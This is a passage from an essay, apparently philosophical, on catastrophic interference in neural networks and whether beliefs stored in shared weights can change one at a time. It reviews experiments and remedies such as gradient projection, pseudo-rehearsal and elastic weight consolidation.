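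None of these scores measures what remains in the weights. Hetherington and Seidenberg found that the network relearned the ones sums faster than it learned unfamiliar sums, an effect called savings, so a network that answers wrongly may still retain some of its earlier training. For much the same reason, Tetewsky, Shultz and Buckingham (1993), in *Reducing retroactive interference in connectionist models of recognition memory*, measured interference by the number of training epochs required.

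### Ratcliff's recognition models

In a typical recognition experiment, people study a series of items and then say which test items they have seen before. Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, modelled this task with encoder networks, which learn to reproduce their input at the output after passing it through a smaller layer of hidden units. The modeller counts an item as recognised if the network reproduces it well, and as new if it doesn't.

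Studying items in sequence caused two problems. The networks rapidly lost well-learned items as they learned new ones, as McCloskey and Cohen also found. Their ability to tell studied items from new ones also declined, or rose and then fell, instead of improving steadily as learning went on. A likely reason is that a network with enough practice at copying becomes good at copying in general, so it also reproduces items it was not trained on, and those count as familiar too. In terms of belief, the collateral change includes gaining false beliefs about what the learner has seen, as well as losing true ones.

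Ratcliff also compared training on single items with training on groups. In the larger networks, the groups were retained better, although the losses were still heavy, and extra hidden units didn't help. This matters for the philosophical argument because adding items one at a time caused more forgetting than adding them in blocks, contrary to what one might have hoped. Training on a single item does nothing to preserve any other item. Training on a group requires the network to find weights that suit all the members, so they protect one another for as long as the training lasts.

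Hetherington and Seidenberg, who had seen Ratcliff's work before publication, accepted that his models behaved unlike people but doubted that the failure would extend to other kinds of learning. Recognition experiments present simple, unrelated items in a strict order, too quickly for people to review the earlier ones, and most learning outside the laboratory is not like that.

### From a block of sums to a single fact

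The arithmetic network failed badly by the definition of independent change, since learning that 2 + 3 = 5 gives no reason to doubt that 1 + 3 = 4. However, the network had to learn seventeen beliefs, while Henry forgets or learns only one.

Dividing the damage by the number of new sums doesn't solve this. In the replication, the network lost 7.4 of its 16 ones after one pass through 16 twos, or nearly one old sum for every two new sums. That doesn't mean a single new sum would have erased half an old sum. The first few new sums may have done most of the harm, or all sixteen may have made small changes that added up, with none large enough alone to make the network get an old sum wrong.

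In one pass through a block of sums, the training program takes one step for each sum, and the steps partly offset each other. To teach a single sum alone, it has to take many steps in a row for that sum, with no steps for other sums to offset them. Teaching one fact might therefore do less total damage than teaching a block, but more damage per fact.

The arithmetic experiment is a hard case in two other ways. If one input unit stands for addition, the codes for 1 + 3 and 2 + 3 each activate seven input units and share six of them, yet the network has to give different answers. French says in a 1993 workshop report, *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks*, that forgetting is worst under these conditions, when the hidden units respond similarly to different items and the output is far from the correct one. Few of Henry's beliefs are as similar to the news about his keys as 1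 + 3 is to 2 + 3.

The network also lacked the background knowledge that people normally take for granted in a learner, since it had learned only the ones addition facts. The same workshop report describes work by Hetherington in which earlier training on many items of the same kind nearly eliminated the interference.

Hetherington and Seidenberg mainly objected to the training schedule, because no school teaches all the ones, drops them, and then teaches all the twos. They phased sums in and out over five stages of ten passes, so that the network was still practising the ones while it learned the twos, threes and fours. After 35 further passes without any practice on the ones, during which it trained on other sums 2,730 times, the network still got 91 per cent of the ones right. So a network can go on learning for a long time without losing an older block if it practises that block while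 learning some of the later ones, but this does not show that atomistic learning is possible.

Of the experiments described so far, only Ratcliff's with single items come close to Henry's case. But those networks had learned their old items one at a time too, whereas Henry adds one belief to a large stock that has had years to settle. James McClelland and colleagues later ran a closer simulation, in which they taught a trained network about penguins.

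Hetherington and Seidenberg took a network that had learned to pronounce 2,897 one-syllable English words over 250 passes, then trained it 20 times on the single word PINT. After each trial, they tested it on TINT, which is spelled almost the same but has a different vowel sound. The error on TINT rose, but two training trials on TINT then brought it below its original level of 8.92.

The result shows that training on a single word can affect another even in a network that has already learned many words, so the damage does not depend on adding a whole block. It doesn't show catastrophic interference. Hetherington and Seidenberg report that the error on TINT rose, not that the network began to mispronounce it, and TINT is about as close to PINT as a word can be. They did not retest the other words in this demonstration. If those words all survived, the network came close to learning one word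 in isolation. But the 20 trials on PINT might instead have disturbed every word that contains an I.

### The test that Network A needs

Network A is small enough to check completely. An experimenter could train the finished Network A on "Fish have eggs" alone, instead of training a separate Network B, and recheck the other sixteen propositions after every training step. Ramsey and colleagues do not report doing this.

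Part of the answer follows from the training formula. "Fish have eggs" turns on seven of the sixteen input units. If every unit connects to every unit in the next row, one training step changes 37 of the network's 73 weights and biases: the 28 weights leading out of those seven units, the 4 weights leading into the output unit, and all 5 biases. All of these help produce the old answers, except for eight weights that no old proposition uses.

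The direction of the first step is predictable too. Suppose the network's output for "Fish have eggs" starts out too low. The step then raises the output unit's bias and all the weights leading into it, and because hidden activations are never negative, this alone raises the output for every proposition. The changes further back in the network also raise it, by making hidden units that push the output up easier to activate and those that push it down harder to activate. A small enough step must therefore move all sixteen old answers towards "true". This is harmless for the ten true propositions, but it moves the answers for the six false ones, including "Fish have legs", in the wrong direction.

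It is unclear whether any of them would change. The squashing function is nearly flat where its output is close to 0, so a false proposition with an output of 0.01 is much harder to shift than one with an output of 0.09. An experimenter would need to record the outputs themselves, because a proposition that rises from 0.09 to 0.11 has crossed the original limit of 0.1 but is still far from "true". Training should stop as soon as the output for "Fish have eggs" passes 0.9, as it did for the old true propositions.

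One run would not be enough, since the result could depend on Network A's random starting weights. The experimenter should also try propositions whose coding is less favorable than that of "Fish have eggs", such as "Dogs have gills". If all sixteen old answers stayed the same in even one run, a network with shared weights would have gained one belief alone, at least as far as can be judged from those sixteen questions. If the network regularly began to judge false propositions true, it would fail the stronger requirement that beliefs can usually change one at a time, although a different training method might still succeed.

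Henry's nap would need a separate test, because Henry loses a belief and every experiment described here adds something. Training Network A to answer "false" to "Dogs have fur" would add a mistake rather than make it forget. A closer test would be to train its answer to that one proposition towards 0.5, halfway between "true" and "false", and then check its answers to the other fifteen.

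## Why shared weights interfere, and when they do not

A training step on "Fish have eggs" can leave Network A's old answers unchanged, even though it changes many weights that help produce them. Each answer depends on many weights, so it stays the same if some of the changes push it up and others push it down by the same amount.

### The overlap formula

Let *f*ᵢ be the network's answer to item *i*, and *y*ᵢ the answer that the modeller wants. The gradient of *f*ᵢ, written ∇*f*ᵢ, is a list with one entry per weight. Each entry is the rate at which the answer to *i* rises as that weight rises. If the training program measures error as ½(*f*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)², one step on item *i* changes the weights by

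Δ*w* = −*η* (*f*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ) ∇*f*ᵢ

where *η* is the learning rate. To find the effect on another item, *j*, multiply each weight's change by the rate at which *f*ⱼ rises with that weight, and add up the products:

Δ*f*ⱼ ≈ −*η* (*f*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ) (∇*f*ᵢ · ∇*f*ⱼ)

The last bracket is a dot product, the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two lists. It measures the overlap between the items. If the overlap is zero, a small step on one item does not change the answer to the other, however large the error.

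Two gradients can have zero overlap even when they involve the same weights. For example, the clerk recorded two numbers, 50 and 30, by writing down only their sum and their difference. The first number is half the sum plus half the difference, so its gradient is (½, ½). The second is half the sum minus half the difference, so its gradient is (½, −½). Their dot product is ¼ − ¼ = 0, although both numbers depend on both entries. A training step that raises the first number adds the same amount to each entry, so the second number stays at 30.

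*Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* (2020) derives a version of the formula for errors instead of answers. A training step on one item also reduces the error on another when their error gradients point in similar directions, which engineers call transfer, but increases it when the gradients point in opposite directions. *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (2018) proposes training networks to share weights where gradients agree and keep weights separate where they conflict.

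The overlap that makes a network forget also makes it generalise. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025), which applies the calculation to language models, treats a network as ideal when every pair of different items has zero overlap. That would suit a list of phone numbers, but practice on one sum would never help with another. For independent change, two beliefs should ideally overlap if and only if they are rationally connected.

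The formula approximates the effect of one small step. Gradients usually change as the weights change, so two items that don't overlap now may overlap later. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) gives the exact result for a whole run of very small steps. The total change in an answer is the sum, over the run, of the errors on the training items, each weighted by that item's overlap with the answer at that moment.

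In Network A, any two propositions overlap, and no term in their dot product is ever negative, so a step on "Fish have eggs" pushes all the old answers the same way. According to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues suggested in 1986 that the many small changes made for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on earlier ones. Within a single step on a network like A, these effects can't cancel. Their size varies because an old answer's gradient is proportional to *f*(1 − *f*). Other things being equal, an answer of 0.09 moves about eight times as far as one of 0.01.

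### Two facts in two weights

A network with two input units, one output unit and no squashing function is small enough to follow by hand. Its answer is the first weight times the first input plus the second weight times the second input. Each fact is represented by a pair of inputs, called its key. The gradient of the answer with respect to the weights is the key, and the formula is exact for steps of any size. An answer of 1 means "true", −1 means "false" and 0 means no opinion.

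Fact 1 has the key (1, 0) and the answer 1, and the network stores it with the weights (1, 0). Fact 2 has the key (0.6, 0.8), and its answer should be −1. The network outputs 0.6 for fact 2 because the two keys overlap by 0.6, so the error is 1.6. The ordinary correction subtracts 1.6 times the second key from the weights, which gives (0.04, −1.28). Fact 2 is now right, but catastrophic interference has reduced the answer to fact 1 by 1.6 × 0.6 = 0.96, from 1 to 0.04.

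A different correction avoids it. Any change at right angles to the first key leaves fact 1 alone, and here that means changing only the second weight. The weights (1, −2) give 1 for fact 1 and −1 for fact 2. The network can lose fact 2 in the same way: at (1, −0.75) it answers 0 to fact 2 and still 1 to fact 1. (Going back to the original weights would not restore ignorance, since the network would lean towards "true" on fact 2, as it did before anyone taught it.)

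This works even when fact 2 has no weight to itself. If both keys are turned through 45 degrees, to roughly (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.14, 0.99), both facts use both weights. Turning the keys together leaves their dot product unchanged, so every answer stays the same as long as the weights turn with them. Ramsey, Stich and Garon pointed out that the same weights underlie all of a network's dispositions, which is true here, yet either fact can still be added or removed alone.

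The trouble appears when someone asks about an item that nobody taught, with the key (0.8, −0.6):

| Weights | Fact 1 | Fact 2 | Untaught item |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), before fact 2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| (0.04, −1.28), ordinary correction | 0.04 | −1 | 0.8 |
| (1, −2), correction that protects fact 1 | 1 | −1 | 2.0 |
| (1, −0.75), fact 2 removed | 1 | 0 | 1.25 |

The ordinary correction made the answer to fact 1 wrong but left the untaught item's answer unchanged, because that item's key is at right angles to the key of fact 2. The protective correction preserved the answer to fact 1 but changed the untaught item's answer from 0.8 to 2.0. With only two weights, no correction can teach fact 2 and preserve both answers, because the answers to facts 1 and 2 determine the weights, and the weights determine the answer to every other key.

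A network with more weights can adjust more answers independently. In Network A, small changes to the 73 weights can adjust at most 73 answers independently. That is more than enough for sixteen propositions, but the network gives an answer to every string of sixteen binary digits, and there are 65,536 of those. Similar items are also harder to adjust independently than different ones. Suppose the key of fact 2 were (0.96, 0.28), much closer to the first key. Learning fact 2 while protecting fact 1 would then move the weights to (1, −7), and the answer for the untaught item would jump to 5.0. If the two keys were identical, no change to the weights could separate the facts.

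So shared storage does not by itself prevent independent change. It limits how many answers can change independently, and whether a change counts as independent depends on which other answers must stay fixed. For Henry, that list is very long. He believes there are no giraffes in his refrigerator, though nobody ever told him so, and he would have been worse off if the news about his keys had made him lose that belief. A training program that protects only what the network was taught may do a lot of damage to beliefs of this kind.

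### French's semi-distributed representations

The idea that overlap causes catastrophic interference is almost as old as the term. French (1991), in *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, called forgetting "a direct consequence of the overlap of distributed representations". He measured the overlap between two items by taking the smaller of their activations at each hidden unit and averaging over the units. If one item produces activations of (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and another produces (0.2, 0.0, 1.0, 0.2), their overlap is (0.2 + 0.0 + 0.9 + 0.1)/4 = 0.3.

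For the weights leading into an output unit, an item's gradient is proportional to its hidden activations. Two items that activate different hidden units therefore have gradients whose dot product is zero in those weights, and they do not interfere there. If activations lie between 0 and 1, items that share active hidden units always interfere in those weights, because there are no negative products to offset the positive ones. In the clerk example, the products cancelled because one entry in the gradients was negative.

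French concluded that designers must trade generalisation against protection from forgetting. A look-up table keeps old items intact because each has its own entry, but it can't generalise as a fully distributed network does, and that network forgets. He hoped for a compromise that spread each item over a few units. One of his examples was Pentti Kanerva's sparse distributed memory, which writes each item to about 1,000 of its million locations, so two unrelated items should share only about one. The memory can store new items without harming old ones until it holds somewhat fewer than 100,000. After that, it loses old items and fails to store new ones.

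To get an ordinary network to behave like this, French added a procedure called activation sharpening. For each training item, the program does the following:

1. It passes the input forward to the hidden units and records their activations.
2. It picks the most active unit, or the few most active, and calculates a higher target for each: *A*(new) = *A*(old) + *α*(1 − *A*(old)). For all the other hidden units it calculates a lower one: *A*(new) = *A*(old) − *αA*(old). With *α* at 0.2, French's setting, 0.6 becomes 0.68 for a chosen unit, and 0.5 becomes 0.4 for one of the rest.
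3. It treats the difference between old and new activations as an error and adjusts the weights between the input and hidden units to reduce it.
4. It runs the input through the whole network and carries out ordinary backpropagation.

Over many repetitions, each item comes to depend on a few strongly active units. A weight hardly changes when its input unit is nearly inactive, so learning a new item mostly disturbs old items that share its active units.

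French tested this on a network with eight input, eight hidden and eight output units. He taught it eleven associations, then a single new one, and then measured how many training cycles it took to relearn one of the original eleven. This is closer to Henry's situation than a whole block of sums. The averages over twenty runs were:

| Hidden units sharpened | Cycles to relearn an old association |
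|---|---|
| None (ordinary backpropagation) | 330 |
| 1 | 81 |
| 2 | 53 |
| 3 | 175 |
| 4 | 326 |
| 5 | 346 |

French stopped every run at 500 cycles, so the larger averages may be too low. Sharpening two units worked best. He suggested this might be because there are only eight ways to pick one hidden unit out of eight, too few for twelve associations, but 28 ways to pick two, and sharpening more units than necessary adds overlap.

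On its first test after learning the new association, the network "invariably did very badly" on the old one, with at least one output unit almost always wrong by more than 0.95. French apparently means this to include the sharpened networks. If so, sharpening made the old association much easier to recover, but did not let the network add a new one and still answer correctly on the old.

French expected sharpening to reduce the network's ability to generalise, because less information contributes to each answer, but he had not yet measured the loss. At the 1993 workshop that French reported on, Stephan Lewandowsky presented simulations in which sharpening reduced interference with no loss of generalisation. Generalisation did suffer in models that give each hidden unit a narrow, fixed range of inputs to respond to. So reducing interference harms generalisation in some designs but not in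 all, at least on small problems. Sharpening also failed on large sets of items, because the number of patterns with only a few active units is limited.

Lewandowsky also reported a remedy that does not confine items to a few units at all. He coded inputs with −1 and 1 in place of 0 and 1, and interference fell substantially. Network A's codes show why this might help. "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have legs" both turn on the same four input units, so their input codes have a dot product of 4. If every 0 becomes −1, the codes agree in eight places and differ in eight, and the dot product is 0. Both propositions now use all sixteen input units, yet the weights leading out of those units contribute nothing to the overlap. (Later weights still may.)

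Signed codes, like the clerk's entries, remove overlap without making storage more local. If a network could avoid interference only by giving each item its own few units, Ramsey, Stich and Garon could reply that it no longer stored information in the widely distributed way their conditional requires.

### Training steps at right angles

In the two-weight example, what saved fact 1 was the direction of the correction. Gradient projection applies the same idea to real networks. Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues (2019), in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, have the training program finish one task and then compute and store the gradients of the network's answers to a sample of that task's examples. It adjusts the stored gradients so that they are all at right angles to one another. When it later trains on a new task, it works out the ordinary gradient *g* and subtracts the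 part that lies along each stored direction *v*:

*g̃* = *g* − Σ (*g* · *v* / *v* · *v*) *v*

It then takes its step along −*g̃*. Farajtabar and colleagues prove that a small enough step in this direction still reduces the error on the new task, as long as *g̃* is not zero. They store gradients of the network's answers rather than its errors because the error gradient is close to zero for an example the network has learned well. Storing that gradient would leave almost nothing to protect, even though the answer is still just as easy to disturb.

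Their main test used handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed way for each of five tasks. After learning all five in sequence, a network with ordinary training classified 60.6 per cent of the first task's images correctly, compared with 79.5 per cent with projection and 93.2 per cent for a network trained on all the tasks together. Both sequential methods scored 92.4 per cent on the last task, so protecting the old tasks had not made the network worse at learning new ones. Another method, which stores old images and constrains each training step using the error gradients on those images, got 85.5 per cent on the first task.

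Projection recovered a little over half of the lost accuracy. Outdated gradients are a more likely reason for the remaining loss than limited storage, since storing more than the 200 gradients used brought diminishing returns. The program computes the gradients when it finishes a task and keeps using them after the weights have changed. Consistent with this explanation, the method works less well with large learning rates. The scores are averages over thousands of images, so they don't show whether any particular answer survived because the program had protected it.

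Storage is also a practical problem. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) reports that the memory required is proportional to the number of stored gradients times the number of weights. The digit network is tiny by current standards, with about 90,000 weights, but its 200 gradients come to about 18 million numbers.

Each task also leaves fewer permitted directions for later learning. According to *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023), the method struggles or breaks down when the inputs of different tasks overlap heavily. The worst case, which *TRGP* (2022) describes, corresponds to two facts with identical keys. The new gradient lies entirely in protected directions, so projection removes all of it and the network learns nothing.

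Protection can also prevent changes that ought to happen. If Henry's belief that his keys are in his jacket pocket is on the protected list, the news about the refrigerator cannot change it. Someone therefore has to work out before training which beliefs the new fact bears on, because the formula does not determine this. Engineers who use projection to edit single facts in language models face the same question.

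### Spare capacity, size and pretraining

The networks of 1989 had enough capacity for both lists, since they learned both when training alternated between them. A network with many more weights than it needs could still forget less, because its weights can change in more directions. Long vectors of random numbers tend to be nearly at right angles to each other. If two such vectors have length 1 and *n* entries, their dot product is typically about 1/√*n* in size, which is 0.1 for a hundred entries and 0.001 for a million. Real items are not random, so we need experiments to find out whether bigger networks forget less.

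Hewson, Sloman and Dubova (2024), in *One system for learning and remembering episodes and rules*, compared small networks with half, one, ten and a hundred times the capacity needed to memorise their training items. The two largest sizes kept more of the first set of associations after learning a second. Early experiments had varied the number of hidden units over a much narrower range. The description of the experiment is inconsistent about whether the second set reused the inputs of the first. This matters because a network can't give two answers to the same input without a signal indicating which set is in use. On images of digits with shuffled pixels, Northeastern University's *Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting for Random Orthogonal Transformation Tasks* reports that extra weights alone improved performance about as much as the best methods designed to reduce forgetting.

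Yet the evidence on size is mixed. *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (2022) found that networks with more units per layer forgot less, partly because their gradients are closer to perpendicular. Others then found that this advantage disappeared with longer training. Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025), in *The Importance of Being Lazy*, offer a way to reconcile the two results. They distinguish lazy training, in which the hidden units' responses to an input hardly change as the network learns, from rich training, in which they change a lot. They varied the degree of change with a single setting and found that extra width reduced forgetting only in the lazy range. Past a certain degree of change, forgetting rose sharply and wider networks did no better than narrow ones. Longer training makes the responses change more, which would explain why it removed the benefit of width.

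The laziest networks forgot little but learned each task less well, and the best overall results came at a setting of about 0.1 on a scale from 0 (lazy) to 1 (rich). These experiments used image classifiers, but the explanation fits the overlap formula. If the hidden responses stay the same, the gradients stay nearly the same too, so a pair of items that starts with little overlap continues to have little. In rich training, the network may develop overlap that was not there at first.

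Pretraining reduces forgetting more, and more consistently, than size does. In *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022) first trained networks on about 14 million images in some 26,000 categories. They then trained the networks to tell apart five kinds of object, such as cats and aeroplanes, followed by five others. While learning the second five, a network with 5.7 million weights lost about 6.5 percentage points of accuracy on the first five, while one with 86.7 million lost less than half a point. Without pretraining, larger networks did not clearly forget less than small ones. Pretrained networks still forgot less when Ramasesh and colleagues cut short their training on the first task to match the accuracy of the others, so higher initial accuracy does not fully explain the benefit.

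They also found that pretrained networks represented different kinds of object more nearly at right angles to each other, and that this effect grew with network size. This agrees with Hetherington's explanation of his much smaller experiments in the early 1990s, which was that a network that already knows a domain gives new items more distinct codes. But earlier work by Ramasesh and others corrected French by finding that forgetting was worst at intermediate overlap, not at the highest. When two tasks have almost everything in common, what the network learns for one may well suit the other, so the damage depends on overlap combined with different demands. Graldi and colleagues add that a broad first task can supply features that later tasks reuse, so the network needs to change them little and trains lazily from then on.

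If pretraining works in people as it does in image classifiers, the early experiments were a poor guide to how learning one new fact would affect Henry.

In recent studies, larger language models did not consistently forget less than smaller ones. *RL's Razor* (2025) compared models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights and found that, for the same gain on science questions, all three lost about the same amount of their earlier ability under ordinary training. *CapTrack* (2026) found no consistent relationship between size and forgetting for most abilities, while *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) found slightly less forgetting in larger models after light training on a small amount of data. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports that larger robot-control models forgot less even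 without pretraining, though it tested only a few sizes.

How a model was pretrained also affects how much it later forgets. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), small language models forgot less if their pretraining had steered them towards weights that tolerate small changes. When pretraining ended, these models predicted text no better than the others, and sometimes worse, but any given change to their weights did less harm.

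Han, Song and Park (2026) give the most direct recent evidence that forgetting depends on the method of training, in *A Deafening Silence*. They further trained language models with up to 12 billion weights, mainly on Korean text, without any of the original data. In models of up to 1.4 billion weights, they also froze one group of weights at a time to find which changes caused the forgetting. In five of the six settings, 31 to 51 per cent of the forgetting came from output weights with tiny gradients, mostly those for words and word fragments that rarely or never appeared in the new text. Freezing these weights did not hinder the learning of Korean.

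When a language model trains on Korean text, each step usually makes the correct next word more likely and every other word slightly less likely. An English word that never appears in the text therefore gets a tiny push downwards at every step. Under plain gradient descent, these pushes might have little effect. But Adam, the usual training rule, divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, so a weight with tiny but consistent gradients moves about as far as one with large gradients. The simple overlap formula leaves out this rescaling, so it can badly underestimate the interference.

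Han and colleagues changed one constant in the update rule, for the output weights only, so that it stopped magnifying the smallest gradients. This removed between 39 and 68 per cent of the forgetting in seven of eight settings, without reducing new learning. It did not help in the eighth, a small model whose performance had collapsed completely. The models' knowledge was just as distributed as before, so sharing weights had not made much of the forgetting unavoidable. However, the new training material was 40 million words and word fragments long, and the study measured forgetting by the average error in predicting English and computer code. Losing a single fact would hardly change that average.

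## Learning a new item without losing the old ones

Han and colleagues' models were learning from a large body of text, but a person can learn one phone number in a few seconds without reviewing any others. In *Atomistic learning in non-modular systems* (2005), Cummins and colleagues argue that this ability is a problem for networks in which every weight can change each time the network learns something. People and most other animals seem to learn this way constantly, so a theory of memory has to explain it.

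In a network with a fixed design, the input and the weights together determine the output, apart from any randomness the modeller builds in. Training therefore has to change shared weights to get a new output from the same input. If it uses only the new item, nothing ensures that the network keeps its old answers.

Cummins and colleagues allow a learner to lose an old item when its memory is full, and to revise other beliefs when the new one gives it reason to. Apart from these exceptions, their standard is close to independent change, but it also requires the learner to train only on the new item.

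Stopping the new item from influencing anything else would protect the old ones, but a learner rarely knows in advance whether a subject has regularities worth generalising. Often the new item is an exception in a subject that mostly follows rules, and then the learner should block generalisation only around the exception. Cummins and colleagues say that this would take "supernatural prescience".

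### A penguin among the birds

McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, taught a network such an exception. They used a design by David Rumelhart. The modeller turns on one input unit for a thing and another for a relation, and the network should turn on the output unit for every word that correctly completes the sentence. For "robin can", the correct words are "grow", "move" and "fly". The network covered two trees, two flowers, two birds and two fish, and broader classes such as "plant" and "animal". After 500 passes through all the true sentences, it represented the two birds by similar patterns of hidden activity, and its patterns for birds were closer to those for fish than to those for flowers.

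A network organised like this handles connected beliefs well. When the training list also includes the fact that a sparrow is a bird, and nothing else about sparrows, the network gives the right answers about what sparrows have and can do wherever robins and canaries are alike. Where robins and canaries differ, its output is a compromise between them.

McClelland and colleagues compared two schedules for teaching the network about the penguin. In focused learning, they presented the new information over and over by itself. In interleaved learning, they added it to the list of old sentences and kept training on the whole list. The learning rate was the same in both.

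The network learned about the penguin much faster with focused learning. But as it learned that penguins can swim and cannot fly, it began to treat all animals, and to a lesser extent all plants, as able to swim and unable to fly. Interleaving took far longer, but the network eventually learned the penguin facts well, with only "a slight hint of interference". McClelland and colleagues plot and describe the damage without giving error values in the text. They measure it by adding up how far each output unit is from its correct activation, then averaging over the fifteen questions about what something can do. By that measure, focused learning did far more harm than interleaving, though not quite as much as McCloskey and Cohen had found.

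The average understates the damage to the answers about birds because it also includes the answers about fish, which improved slightly, since a fish can do everything a penguin can. Most of the damage was to outputs where the old answer differed from the penguin's, such as "fly" for the robin. The curves don't cover other kinds of question, so they don't show whether the network still gave "feathers" for the robin.

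Focused learning fails the test of independent change. News about penguins gives a learner some reason to wonder whether an unfamiliar bird can fly, but no reason to doubt that robins can, and certainly none to think that oaks can swim.

### Two stores in the brain

McClelland and colleagues proposed that the mammalian brain has this problem too, and gets around it with a second learning system. In their theory of complementary learning systems, the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, stores new experiences quickly. It later reinstates them in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, and each reinstatement changes the connections there only a little. Because these reinstatements alternate with other experiences, the neocortex in effect gets interleaved training.

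Much of the evidence comes from brain damage. After surgeons removed large parts of the hippocampus and nearby tissue on both sides of his brain, the patient HM had a profound memory deficit for events after the operation and in the weeks and months before it, but his older memories seemed intact. In two experiments, rats whose hippocampal system was damaged within a day of an experience performed at chance when tested on it, while rats damaged later did much better. Fading alone would make a memory worse with delay, so the way the brain stored it must have changed.

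If the theory is right, how independently a belief can change may depend on its age, although people don't ordinarily distinguish old beliefs from new ones in this way. Henry's belief about where he put his keys this morning would still depend on the fast store, so he could lose it during a nap without any change to the cortical connections that hold what he knows about cars and refrigerators. His belief that robins can fly is decades old and would depend on connections that also serve his beliefs about canaries.

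McClelland and colleagues also mention a case in which focused learning seems to damage a real cortex. Michael Merzenich told them that highly repetitive hand or limb tasks reduced the diversity of responses in the relevant sensory areas, with a loss of coordination that mixed practice could correct. This evidence is a personal communication about skilled movement, which may be a poor guide to beliefs.

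French (1997), in *Pseudo-recurrent connectionist networks*, tested slow learning without interleaving. He trained a small network to copy twelve patterns, then taught it two new associations that reversed a pattern instead of copying it. He tried learning rates from 0.01 down to 0.0001, each time continuing until the network had learned the new pair. Over 50 runs, the network never got more than one of the twelve old patterns right, and the overall rate of correct answers never exceeded 1 per cent. Relearning the old patterns took as long as learning them the first time. The early arithmetic experiments had not made this comparison of learning rates at equal success on the new material.

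French chose the two associations to be as disruptive as possible, and the network had only four hidden units. He reports no run on all fourteen associations together, so the network may have been too small to hold them all. Still, small steps in a harmful direction clearly add up to the same harm. French presents the result as a correction to McClelland and colleagues, which is a little unfair, since their stated principle is that new material should be introduced gradually *and* interleaved with the old.

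### Rehearsing material that is no longer there

Rehearsal means mixing old items, or stand-ins for them, into the training on new ones. It is the simplest remedy and probably the most reliable, because the training program then measures the error on the old items and corrects it. The program retrains the whole network, searching for weights that suit all the items at once, and does nothing to keep the items apart.

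French objects that the old items are usually no longer available to present again. People keep seeing examples of cars and children, but French had not seen his grandfather's handmade kitchen table for twenty years. He still remembered it vividly, even though he had seen thousands of other tables since.

In 1995 Anthony Robins proposed a substitute that needs no stored examples. The modeller feeds the trained network random inputs and records whatever comes out. Each random input together with its output is a pseudo-pattern, a sample of how the network behaves before the new lesson. French built this into a network with two parts, one for final storage and one for early processing. To teach it a new item, he did the following:

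1. He fed random inputs through the final-storage part and kept its outputs as the "correct" answers for those inputs.
2. He trained the early-processing part on the new item together with these pseudo-patterns, going through the mixture until the network had learned all of it.
3. He copied the weights of the early-processing part into final storage and discarded the pseudo-patterns.

He tested it on twenty members of the US Congress, using their votes on sixteen issues to predict their party. The network learned the members one at a time and never saw one again after moving on. After the twentieth, a network trained the ordinary way was within 0.2 of the right answer for about 40 per cent of them. Adding five pseudo-patterns to the training for each member raised this to 65 per cent, and fifty raised it to 85 per cent. With twenty-five, the network was still within 0.2, on average, for each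 of the last eight members, and forgetting got gradually worse for members learned earlier.

Even with fifty pseudo-patterns, the network lost three items in twenty, so it did not learn new items independently of the old ones. But its losses look much more like ordinary forgetting than catastrophic interference.

Pseudo-patterns can also protect answers that nobody taught, such as Henry's about giraffes in the refrigerator, because random questions sample all the answers the network would give. Cummins and colleagues point out that the procedure protects meaningless answers as well as significant ones, so it preserves a lot of what they call "trash", and any error that gets in tends to stay until someone corrects it explicitly. Preserved trash can also generalise to meaningful inputs that resemble it. They suggest that this might explain errors that people make spontaneously and stick to,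 which are hard to reproduce in an ordinary network.

Like gradient projection, pseudo-patterns can also hold in place an old belief that the new fact ought to change.

### Whether a rehearsed belief is separate

Cummins and colleagues judged pseudo-patterns the most promising fix so far, but held that the resulting learning only looks atomistic from the outside and strictly speaking is not. When a teacher presents one fact, the pupil seems to learn only that fact, but a program inside the pupil retrains the network on it and fifty others.

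Beliefs can count as separate even if they survive only because something rehearses them. Without rehearsal, the next lesson would destroy them, so their independence seems to depend on the maintenance procedure, but the same is true of many things that people ordinarily count as separate. A librarian who adds a book to a full shelf may have to move every other book along, and some would fall if she stopped halfway, but the library can still acquire one book at a time.

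If Henry learns where his keys are and keeps every unconnected belief, he has gained one belief alone, whatever his brain did overnight. Rehearsal that worked perfectly would therefore satisfy the requirement of independent change, but only if it finished before the damage showed. On the common-sense view of belief, a learner does not lose half his beliefs at lunchtime and get them back in his sleep.

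Ramsey, Stich and Garon's objection that such beliefs cannot act separately would remain. Pseudo-patterns preserve a sample of the network's overall behaviour. The beliefs survive because they are part of that behaviour, not because each one is picked out and protected.

### Springs on the weights

Elastic weight consolidation replaces rehearsal with a record of which weights mattered. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, have the training program finish one task and store its final weights, *w*\*. When it trains on the next task, it minimises

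*L*(*w*) = *L*ₙₑw(*w*) + Σᵢ (*λ*/2) *F*ᵢ (*w*ᵢ − *w*ᵢ\*)²

*L*ₙₑw is the error on the new task, and *λ* sets how much the old task matters compared with the new one. *F*ᵢ estimates how important weight *i* was to the old task, and is large if a small change to that weight would greatly alter the probabilities the network gives to its answers on that task. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that pulls each weight back to its old value, with stiffer springs on the important weights.

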